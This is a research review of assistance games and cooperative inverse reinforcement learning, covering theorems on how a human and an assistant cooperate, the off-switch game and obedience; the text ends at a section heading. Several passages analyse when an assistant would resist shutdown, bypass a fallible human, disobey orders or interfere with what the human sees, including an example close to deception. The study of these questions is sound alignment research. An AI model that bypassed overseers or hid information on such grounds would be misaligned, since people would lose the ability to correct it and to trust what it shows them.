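# Assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning since 2016: what the research programme produced

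## What an assistance game is and what the programme promised

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task. The machine's only aim is to get the person what the person wants, but at the start only the person knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the game, which was first known by the paper's title, usually shortened to CIRL. Over the following years Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, all at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with colleagues to make the game central to a larger proposal that researchers should stop building machines around a fixed objective and instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it while helping them. Russell calls the goal "provably beneficial" AI, meaning machines that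 can be proved good for people under stated assumptions.

### What Russell thinks is wrong with fixed objectives

Russell uses "standard model" for the way AI researchers have set up their problems since the 1950s, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner gets a map, a destination and a measure to minimise, such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a score to maximise. Control theorists and economists work in the same way. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this model a mistake, despite its achievements.

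His usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish was granted exactly, so his food, drink and family turned to gold too. This was a disaster because the wish left out almost everything Midas cared about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more ordinary example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum cleaner is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. Its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

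Russell argues that greater ability makes this worse, because a capable machine will also protect its objective from interference. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee, which needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. People may therefore be unable to correct an objective they stated badly. Russell's remedy is for the machine to treat whatever people ask for as evidence about what they want. In an interview for Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), he imagined a machine that would have asked Midas whether he meant to turn his relatives to gold too.

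The argument depends on the premise that people can rarely write down their objectives completely. Russell supports this premise with examples rather than a proof, and he grants that it fails for chess, Go and other artificial problems, where the standard model works well.

### Rewards, beliefs and inference from behaviour

The formal definition builds on a few older ideas, which can be introduced with a coffee-making machine, the running example in Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

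A reward function scores how good each state and action is, such as 1 for a cup of coffee on the table at seven, 0 for an empty table, and −5 for a flooded counter. A Markov decision process (MDP) combines a reward function with a set of states (beans in the grinder, water in the tank), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

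In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the machine does not see the whole state, as it would in an MDP. It may not know, for example, whether the milk in a closed fridge has gone off. It therefore works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after every observation. A classic result is that an optimal policy can depend on the current belief alone and ignore the rest of the history. An action such as opening the fridge can be worth taking purely for what it reveals. MDPs can be solved efficiently, whereas POMDPs are PSPACE-complete and much harder in the worst case.

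Inverse reinforcement learning runs the MDP backwards. Ordinary planning goes from a reward function to behaviour; here the machine watches behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Two difficulties come up at once. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour (one that scores everything zero fits all behaviour), and people make mistakes. Researchers commonly deal with the mistakes through a human model called Boltzmann rationality:

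P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here θ stands for the reward parameters, the hidden quantities that determine the person's reward function. Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose the coffee machine considers two tastes equally likely: coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, or the other way round. With β = 2, a coffee lover picks coffee about 88% of the time. After one morning on which the person chooses coffee, the machine's belief that they prefer coffee rises from 50% to 88%, and after a second it rises to 98%. With β = 0.5, the same two mornings raise it only to 73%, because the machine assumes the person's choices are a much less reliable guide to their taste.

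The list of candidate tastes does too. Hadfield-Menell describes a person who mostly likes rich drinks but keeps a weekly calorie budget. The machine's model leaves out the budget, so the machine assumes the person chose the occasional light coffee by accident and eventually "corrects" the choice.

### Making the human a player

Researchers had modelled assistance before 2016. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) defined the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the user's goal, such as the dish the user is cooking or the folder the user is trying to reach. They had presented a first version in 2007 under the name "assistant POMDP". They proved that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic, so they used approximations. The resulting assistants substantially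 reduced the user's effort in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a folder-navigation tool on a real desktop.

Fern and colleagues' earlier model already contains much of the assistance game, including the shared reward and the hidden goal. However, it represents the user as a fixed policy, a part of the environment whose actions give clues about the goal. That policy need not be a good one, but it does not change because an assistant is watching.

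Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to learn a person's reward function and then acting on it. The first is that if the person wants coffee, a machine that copied their reward function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the machine's objective. The second, more fundamental flaw is that the usual method assumes people act as efficiently as they would alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who expects help will explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are, and a good assistant will ask what the button with the steam symbol does. To capture this behaviour, the model has to treat the human as a second decision-maker.

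The resulting game has these parts:

- S, the states of the world, which both players see.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant. (The subscript R comes from the paper's own notation.)
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state given what both players do.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ. Only the human observes the true one, and it stays the same throughout the game.
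- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward function, which both players share.
- P₀(s, θ), the prior: a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters, known to both players.
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

Play begins with a random draw of s and θ from P₀. At each step both players see the state and act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves on. Both earn R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but the assistant chooses its actions from the history of states and actions alone. It cannot simply read its score and work back to θ. The human's policy may depend on θ as well. A solution is a pair of policies (π_H, π_R) that maximises the joint expected return:

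E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ]

The expectation is taken over the prior as well as over chance events in the world. Teaching and learning arise because the players share one reward, although the formula has no explicit term for either. The human gains by making θ clear when that leads to better help later, and the assistant gains by learning θ.

An optimal pair of policies is the best the human and the machine could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish this from solving the problem in practice, since a real person and machine have made no such agreement and may misread each other.

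The assistant has a fixed objective, which is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The standard model is the special case in which the prior puts all its weight on a single θ. The difference is in when information about θ can arrive. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* concedes that if no further evidence about the objective can ever come in, uncertainty changes nothing, because the machine may as well maximise the average over the candidate objectives, which is again a fixed objective. Uncertainty affects behaviour only while the machine can still learn about θ from the human. Much of the later dispute about deference, meaning the machine's leaving decisions to the human, concerns what happens when it can no longer do so.

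The definition is still in use. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts from a human who knows the goal, an assistant with a belief over goals, and a pair of strategies that together maximise discounted return. Unlike in the original definition, the players take turns.

### The centre and the three principles

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) launched the same year and announced this in a notice dated 29 August 2016, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the centre of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell led the centre, and its investigators included Abbeel and Dragan, as well as researchers at Cornell and Michigan.

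In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell put the case to a general audience as three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the game, these principles correspond to the shared reward function, the prior over θ, and the human actions that the assistant observes. Russell uses "behaviour" broadly, and in *If We Succeed* he counts commands, requests, inaction and even social structures as evidence.

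According to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022), machines built on these principles behave cautiously, defer to people, allow people to switch them off and, "under some conditions", are provably beneficial. Russell's earlier essay was even more guarded, offering proofs for simple cases under assumptions that were "reasonable (if not strictly true)". Hadfield-Menell warns in his thesis that when a human's actions serve only to communicate, a human and an assistant who rely on different codes can do arbitrarily badly together.

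The research centre CHAI works on more than assistance games. Its researchers published 54 papers on many subjects in the eighteen months to the end of 2021. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) lists assistance games as one of five areas, alongside recommender systems, cooperation among several agents, the social effects of AI, and attacks on deep learning systems, which included a simple way to beat superhuman Go programs. The Go result is a success for CHAI but provides no evidence about assistance games. CHAI remains active and scheduled its tenth annual workshop for 2026.

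### How to judge a programme like this

It makes sense to judge the research programme by several separate tests, because a method can spread for reasons unrelated to its theorems, and those theorems can be sound even if no company uses them.

The theorems should be informative as well as true. For example, an assistant has non-negative value to the human if it can always do nothing, shares the human's reward and holds a correct prior, because an optimal pair of policies then does at least as well on average as the human would without help. This result nearly restates the definition. A theorem is more useful if it describes behaviour that nobody built into the definition, or if it still holds when the prior or the human model is somewhat wrong.

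Russell also envisaged useful products, such as digital assistants and household machines, but in his 2022 report he placed the work in "only the first phase" of becoming a practical framework. An assistant would show practical progress if it played the game with real people on sizeable tasks and helped them more than a machine trained by ordinary means. Fern and colleagues had already shown that a simpler model could save users effort, so a demonstration on a toy problem adds little unless the benefit comes from treating the human as a player.

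The programme's own criteria for success include adoption in practice. Russell wrote in the 2022 report that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored", and that the new model must become the normal approach in mainstream AI. Language models are the obvious place to look for adoption, and developers have mostly trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce outputs that score well on a network fitted to human judgements.

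Changes in what other people think and do are the hardest to measure. Open Philanthropy funded CHAI largely because it expected a centre at a major university to draw researchers into AI safety and help establish it as a field. It forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. A centre could meet that mark without producing any useful results about assistance games. Crediting the programme with these changes therefore requires evidence that traces them to its work, such as a researcher who took the idea to another laboratory, a concept that others adopted, or a design decision that somebody made differently because of the idea.

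## Theorems about how a human and an assistant should cooperate

Most theorems on assistance games are about how the human should teach and the assistant should learn when they share a reward, and how much computation it takes to find the best pair of policies.

### Turning two players into one planner

Planning is very hard when players share a reward but hold different information, because each has to allow for everything the others may have seen. The general problem, called a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it need doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is easier, because the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ.

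The proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator that sees only what both of them see. Because the coordinator does not know θ, it gives the human a rule with one action for each possible θ, such as "grind beans if you want coffee, fill the kettle if you want tea", and gives the assistant a single action. The human takes the action the rule lists for the true θ, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ from what the human did.

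The coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameters. For every pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same return. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the present state and the assistant's belief about θ, so neither player needs to remember the rest of the history.

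The reduced problem is still intractable in general. POMDPs are already hard to solve, and this one has an enormous number of actions because the coordinator must choose a whole rule for the human at every step. There are |A_H|^|Θ| such rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any of the assistant's actions. If both players have three actions and θ has six possible values, the coordinator has 2,187 options per step. With twenty possible values, it has about ten billion.

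The reduction also assumes that the two players agree on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players might arrive at compatible policies.

### Why a human who acts as if alone teaches badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an efficient demonstration can teach the assistant poorly. They analysed a two-stage version of the game in which the human acts while the assistant watches, and the assistant then acts without further guidance. Because the assistant has nothing more to learn in the second stage, it does best to maximise reward for the average θ under its belief.

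In their example, which Russell retells in *Human Compatible*, a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

Suppose the human acts as if alone. They make two clips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each only at exactly 0.5, where every choice is worth the same. An assistant that expects this behaviour takes two clips as evidence that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. At that average, 90 clips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the assistant makes 90 clips. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 staples if the human makes two staples, and 50 of each if the human makes one of each.

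A human who foresees these responses can choose among three totals:

| Human makes | Assistant then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clips | 90 clips | 92θ | 48.8 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 43.2 |

One of each is the best choice when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), because 51 then exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). At θ = 0.53, two clips are worth 1.06 and one of each is worth 1, so the human loses 0.06 on their own turn but gains 2.3 on the assistant's turn. The assistant has no reason to respond differently once it knows the human plays this way, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

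If the human makes one of each, an assistant that still expects the human to act as if alone will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. When θ is actually 0.53, that conclusion is wrong, but it still leads the assistant to make the right batch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved only that games like this exist, and in this one teaching adds little reward. Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns 69 when the human acts as if alone and about 69.27 when the human teaches. They would earn about 69.28 if the assistant knew θ from the start. Teaching recovers nearly all the reward lost to the assistant's ignorance, but that loss is less than half a percent.

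### Computing the human's reply

Researchers needed a way to solve larger games to find out whether teaching matters more in them. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) developed a method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on a simulated kitchen. The human wants one of several dishes but cannot tell the assistant which. Both players add ingredients one at a time, and each receives a reward of 1 if they finish the right dish and 0 otherwise.

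Exact POMDP algorithms work backwards from the last step. They build conditional plans for the assistant, such as "add meat now, then add bread if the human adds bread, or tomatoes if the human adds tomatoes", and compute the value of each plan with a formula called a Bellman update. Under the 2016 reduction, the algorithm also has to try every rule that the human might follow. Malik and colleagues saw that it can skip this search. The human knows θ, and within any one plan the assistant's responses are already settled, so the algorithm can compute directly which action the human would prefer:

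V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · V_v(a_H)(s′)

Here σ is a plan that begins with the assistant's action a_R and continues with the plan v(a_H) after the human takes action a_H. The state s includes θ.

Malik and colleagues proved that this update still finds an optimal policy and that it reduces the computation in each step by a factor of |A_H| to the power |Θ|. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old update took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.31 seconds. The assistant still has to plan over its possible beliefs, so exact solutions remain limited to small games. Approximate versions of the method worked on a kitchen problem with about ten billion states, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) used deep reinforcement learning for large games.

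In the kitchen game, teaching made a large difference. Suppose the dish is either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the assistant starts by adding meat. A human who wants soup and acts as if alone may well add bread. Both dishes need bread, so the assistant learns little. In games of this kind, pairs that relied on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to make the right dish up to half the time.

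The optimal human-assistant pair always succeeded. In that pair, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits a turn. Waiting would waste a turn if the human were cooking alone. Here, although the game's rules don't define waiting as a signal, the assistant can infer from it that the human wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes.

### Teaching an assistant that expects to be taught

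Malik and colleagues' update also works for a human who makes mistakes. The algorithm replaces the maximum over human actions with an average, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already solved the game for one such human, who follows the Boltzmann model. Two equations describe the solution, where b is the assistant's belief about θ and b′ is its belief after seeing the human act:

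π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

The two equations depend on each other because the value Q of a human action depends on what the assistant will conclude from it, and what the assistant should conclude depends on how the human chooses. Fisac and colleagues call a solution to both equations a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The human is "pedagogic" because they choose actions partly to teach the assistant, and the assistant is "pragmatic" because it assumes the human does this when it interprets their actions.

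In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and the human's reliability set at β = 5, the human and assistant cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human ignored the assistant's inferences and the assistant expected this. The gap was much smaller at β = 1, where the human's choices are close to random, with figures of 29% and 24%.

These simulated humans behaved as the assistant's human model assumed. Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs, in which the assistant planned for a perfectly rational human but was paired with an error-prone one, or the reverse. Pairs in which the human taught still succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the human acted as if alone, success fell to about 70% for a rational human and about 40% for an error-prone one. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether people actually teach.

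Fisac and colleagues also assume that the human can work out what the assistant currently believes. Even then, the equations may have more than one solution. If a human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, matching the colours is an equilibrium, but so is swapping them, provided both players expect the swap. The theory does not determine which convention a person will use. People often choose the one that seems most natural, and Fisac and colleagues left modelling that tendency to later work.

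*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, identifies a class of games in which the players can find the right convention quickly. In its example, a human and an assistant have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, either at the side or on top. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one in each place. The assistant initially gives A a probability of 20%.

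Suppose the assistant expects the human to act as if alone. Such a human always builds at the side if they want A, and does so half the time if they want B. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises the assistant's probability of A only to 33%, so it puts its own block on top, which completes B. If the human builds on top, the assistant builds at the side and again completes B, so a human who wants A cannot get it either way.

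A pragmatic assistant also models what a human would do if they expected to be misunderstood in this way. A human who wants B would build on top, because that leaves no doubt. A block at the side therefore indicates A, and the assistant's belief in A approaches certainty as the modelled human approaches perfect rationality. The argument requires the imagined literal-minded assistant to make occasional mistakes, because otherwise both of the human's moves would lead to the same shape and neither could serve as a signal.

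The theorem covers games that meet two conditions. Each goal must have signalling actions that are not the best choice for any other goal, and the human and assistant must do as well with signalling as they would if the assistant had known the goal from the start. One round of this reasoning then gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game, in time proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|.

The paperclip game fails both conditions, since the human has only three actions to signal infinitely many values of θ, and the human at θ = 0.53 gives up 0.06 in reward to send the signal. The theorem also does not cover games in which one action is the best signal for several goals. "Corrigible" here means that the human can steer the assistant to any goal from any starting belief, a narrower property than accepting shutdown.

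### Learning the reward while acting on it

Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, argued for assistance without assuming that the human is a skilled teacher. They treated the human's policy as known and fixed, which turns the game into a single-agent POMDP for the assistant. They compared this with reward learning, in which a system first learns a reward function from human feedback and then acts to maximise it. Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all communication happens before any action. If the model of the human is correct, the best assistant without that restriction does at least as well on average.

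In small simulated kitchens, Shah and colleagues showed what an assistant can do when it is free to act before it finishes learning what the human wants. If it doesn't know which pie to make, it can prepare the dough, which every pie needs, and wait for an answer before using any fruit. It can also put off questions until the answers matter, asking how to dispose of wormy apples only if it finds some. A system that has to finish learning before it acts must ask about every possibility in advance or do without the answer.

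Both behaviours come from planning around information that will arrive later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) isolates this effect in a "delayed specification" game, in which the assistant can learn nothing about the true reward function until after some time t, when it learns the function itself. The assistant should therefore judge each state it could be in at time t by the best return it could still achieve from there, averaged over all the candidate rewards. This can lead it to keep its options open, because a state that is excellent for one reward and useless for the rest may score worse than one from which it could still do fairly well on any of them.

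The argument for assistance is strongest against systems that learn a reward and act on it in strictly separate stages. A developer can recover some of the benefit by alternating between learning and acting, but the system still won't take later feedback into account when it chooses its actions. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) makes the same distinction between its own method, which accounts for how hard a suggestion is for the user to evaluate, and methods that choose questions only to learn a reward. Shah and colleagues' argument does not make the POMDP easier to solve, and it requires someone to supply a model of the human.

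### When a helpful assistant hides information

The theorems so far assume that both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) and asked whether an assistant that shares the human's reward could still have reason to hide information from the human. They define an action as interfering with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human strictly more information.

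Sometimes the shared reward is enough to prevent this. Suppose an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the human does best by not running it, which earns 0. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation worked, and earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log may reveal that its installation failed. Earlier work had shown that RLHF can reward a system for hiding such errors. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

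An assistant that knows more than the human may need to interfere with what the human sees. In one example, a human asks for a list of available versions of a software package. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the machine, and it can influence the human only by removing entries from the list. In every optimal pair of policies, the assistant interferes. It can, for instance, remove the incompatible versions and let the human pick from the rest.

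A human who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also defined interference for whole policies, accounting for what the human can infer from knowing the policy. They proved that, by this definition, there is always an optimal pair without interference. The assistant also doesn't need to interfere if it can tell the human which versions work, as long as sending messages carries no penalty and the human reliably understands them.

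The human's own habits can also give the assistant a reason to interfere with what the human sees. Suppose a person cares a great deal whether a computer has a graphics processor and only a little about the brand of its main chip. Offered two machines without graphics processors, they choose by brand and reveal nothing about how much they value a graphics processor. An assistant that will later have to choose a machine for them can do better by making one of the two appear to have a graphics processor and seeing which they pick. This is much closer to deception than shortening a list is. Emmons and colleagues proved that neither kind of interference is necessary if both players can send each other messages freely.

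Human error is another reason for an assistant to withhold information, and it applies even when neither player has private information. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which gives only the better setting. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational human gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This calculation ignores the manual's length. The manual does worse because it reveals when only 1 is at stake, and the modelled human is then less careful and chooses wrongly 27% of the time. Emmons and colleagues proved that for every value of β there is a game in which every optimal assistant withholds information from such a human.

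These results show that giving an assistant the human's own reward does not make it transparent. They also limit the 2016 simplification, since finding an optimal pair of policies is again NEXP-hard in general once the assistant can have private information.

### Learning to cooperate without a prior agreement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open in 2016 how two separate players arrive at strategies that work well together. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave a partial answer in July 2026 in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which studies a game of T short rounds. In each round the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The θs can follow any sequence fixed before play begins.

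They measure success by "assistance regret", which compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds:

regret = α · (total for the best fixed pair) − (total actually earned)

Searching for that best pair directly is impractical, because 20 possible values of θ and 10 actions for each player already give 10³⁰ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues made the problem manageable by treating an assistant policy as a menu that lists one assistant response for each human action. The human picks the entry that is best for the current θ. Adding an entry to a short menu helps at least as much as adding it to a longer one that contains the same entries. This property is called submodularity, and known efficient algorithms use it to find a menu with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible menu's value.

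With α set to 1 − 1/e, the regret grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round, measured against 63% of the best pair's total, shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code the human can use to announce a change of policy, the regret grows only as the square root of T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. The bound concerns the worst case, so players may do much better in a particular game.

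The proof relies on the human changing policy rarely and on the assistant keeping a separate learning algorithm for each human action, so that it can catch up after a change. The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it has received.

Letting the assistant see those rewards is a significant departure from the original game, in which it never observes its score. The theorem also places heavy demands on the human, who has to run an optimisation algorithm over all past values of θ and play their half of the result. It applies more directly to two programs learning to cooperate than to a person and a program. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case described in the 2016 definition, a long interaction in which θ stays the same throughout.

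## Theorems about when an uncertain machine accepts being switched off

In an assistance game, the assistant learns what the human wants from the human's actions, which can include switching the assistant off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether this gives an assistant a reason to leave its off switch working. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable the switch, as Russell's coffee-fetching machine does. Soares and colleagues had tried in 2015 to remove that reason by adding terms to the machine's utility function, but at best this made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

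### One decision with an off switch

Suppose the assistant is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The human knows U. The assistant has only a probability distribution over it, and three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the human. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the assistant off, which is worth 0.

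A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options, so an assistant paired with a rational human never loses by waiting, however confident it is. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, because it avoids the harm of bad actions that acting would risk and keeps the benefit of good actions that switching off would lose.

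For example, suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 with equal chance. Acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human approves the action in the good case and vetoes it in the bad one.

The proof is a one-line inequality that relies mainly on the assumptions that the human knows U and acts on it. The result is still informative because the assistant gets no reward for obedience. It waits because the human's decision provides information about U. If the switch instead operated at random, letting the action through with some probability q regardless of U, waiting would be worth q · E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

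Uncertainty is just as necessary, because an assistant that is certain of U learns nothing from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is optimal for such an assistant only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then the best alternative is equally good.

### When the human makes mistakes

People make mistakes, so an assistant should sometimes not defer to them. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

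In the numerical example, let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

½ · (1 − e) · 10 + ½ · e · (−8) = 5 − 9e

This exceeds the 1 that acting is worth only if e is below 4/9.

If e is fixed at 0.2 and p is the assistant's probability that the action is good, acting is worth 18p − 8 and waiting is worth 9.6p − 1.6. The assistant switches itself off if p is below 1/6, waits if p is between 1/6 and about 0.76, and acts without waiting if p is higher. The human is equally reliable in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the assistant's confidence.

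In general, waiting beats acting when

8 · (1 − p) · (1 − e) > 10 · p · e

The left side is the harm that the human's correct vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit that mistaken vetoes destroy. The confidence at which the assistant stops waiting depends on the human's error rate:

| Human's error rate | Assistant acts without waiting when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.001 | 0.999 |
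| 0.01 | 0.988 |
| 0.05 | 0.938 |
| 0.2 | 0.762 |
| 4/9 | 0.5 |

Whether the assistant defers therefore depends on how uncertain it is relative to how often the human errs. A sufficiently confident assistant will bypass any human who sometimes errs. Deference also depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −8, an assistant facing a 20% error rate would keep deferring until it was about 99.75% sure the action was good.

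Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that this comparison covers every case of the one-decision game. Whatever the shape of the assistant's belief and whatever the pattern of human mistakes, the best choice depends on five numbers. They are the probability p that the action is good, its average value g if it is good, its average harm h if it is bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in the good case and the bad case. Then

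acting is worth p · g − (1 − p) · h

waiting is worth p · r₊ · g − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · h

(The printed theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof uses the right term.) An assistant may therefore have good reason to trust a person's approvals more than their vetoes, or the reverse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had solved a narrower case in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. They used the Boltzmann model for the human's choice and assumed that the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

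Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the human's choice, and the second is what the assistant would lose if the human overruled it at random. As σ shrinks towards zero with μ fixed, the first term vanishes but the second generally does not, so an assistant that becomes sure enough stops waiting for the human's decision. The objection known as fully updated deference starts from this result.

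A designer can't solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an assistant that gets a noisy estimate of each customer's U. Customers did best when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, because it could no longer tell which action to propose. The loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

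### The cost of obeying every order

The off-switch game ends after one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a long series of decisions. In each round the human orders an action, and the assistant either carries it out or does something else. The assistant learns about θ from these orders, although the human sometimes orders the wrong action.

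Milli and colleagues compared an assistant that always obeys with one that takes the best action for the average θ under its belief. They proved that the second never does worse on average, and that the two behave identically only if the human is rational. After seeing a hundred earlier orders, the second assistant may recognise the next one as a mistake that an obedient assistant would carry out.

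The assistant obeys less as it learns. Once its estimate of θ is good enough, it follows only the orders that are best. It eventually gains more from disobedience when the human is more error-prone, but the gain takes longer to arrive because bad orders are poor evidence about θ.

These results assume that the assistant's model of the human is right. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that could matter to the human, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the assistant's model. The assistant then disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A sensible order can look like a mistake if no θ in the model makes it the best choice, as with the drinker whose calorie budget was missing from the machine's model. Adding irrelevant features had a milder effect. The assistant became more obedient, but still did better than one that always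 obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features, using an assistant that ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. Such an assistant follows the first order it gets whenever any θ in its model could justify that order. It can therefore obey for, say, ten rounds and count how many of those orders its model could justify if each were the first. If its model can't justify enough of them, it is probably missing features and the assistant should go on obeying. In simulations this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Misjudging how error-prone the human is also doesn't change this assistant's behaviour, whereas it can change the behaviour of the theoretically optimal one.

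Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. That advice comes from distrust of the assistant's model, not from the assistance game itself, in which the optimal assistant already obeys exactly as much as it should.

### When asking has a cost

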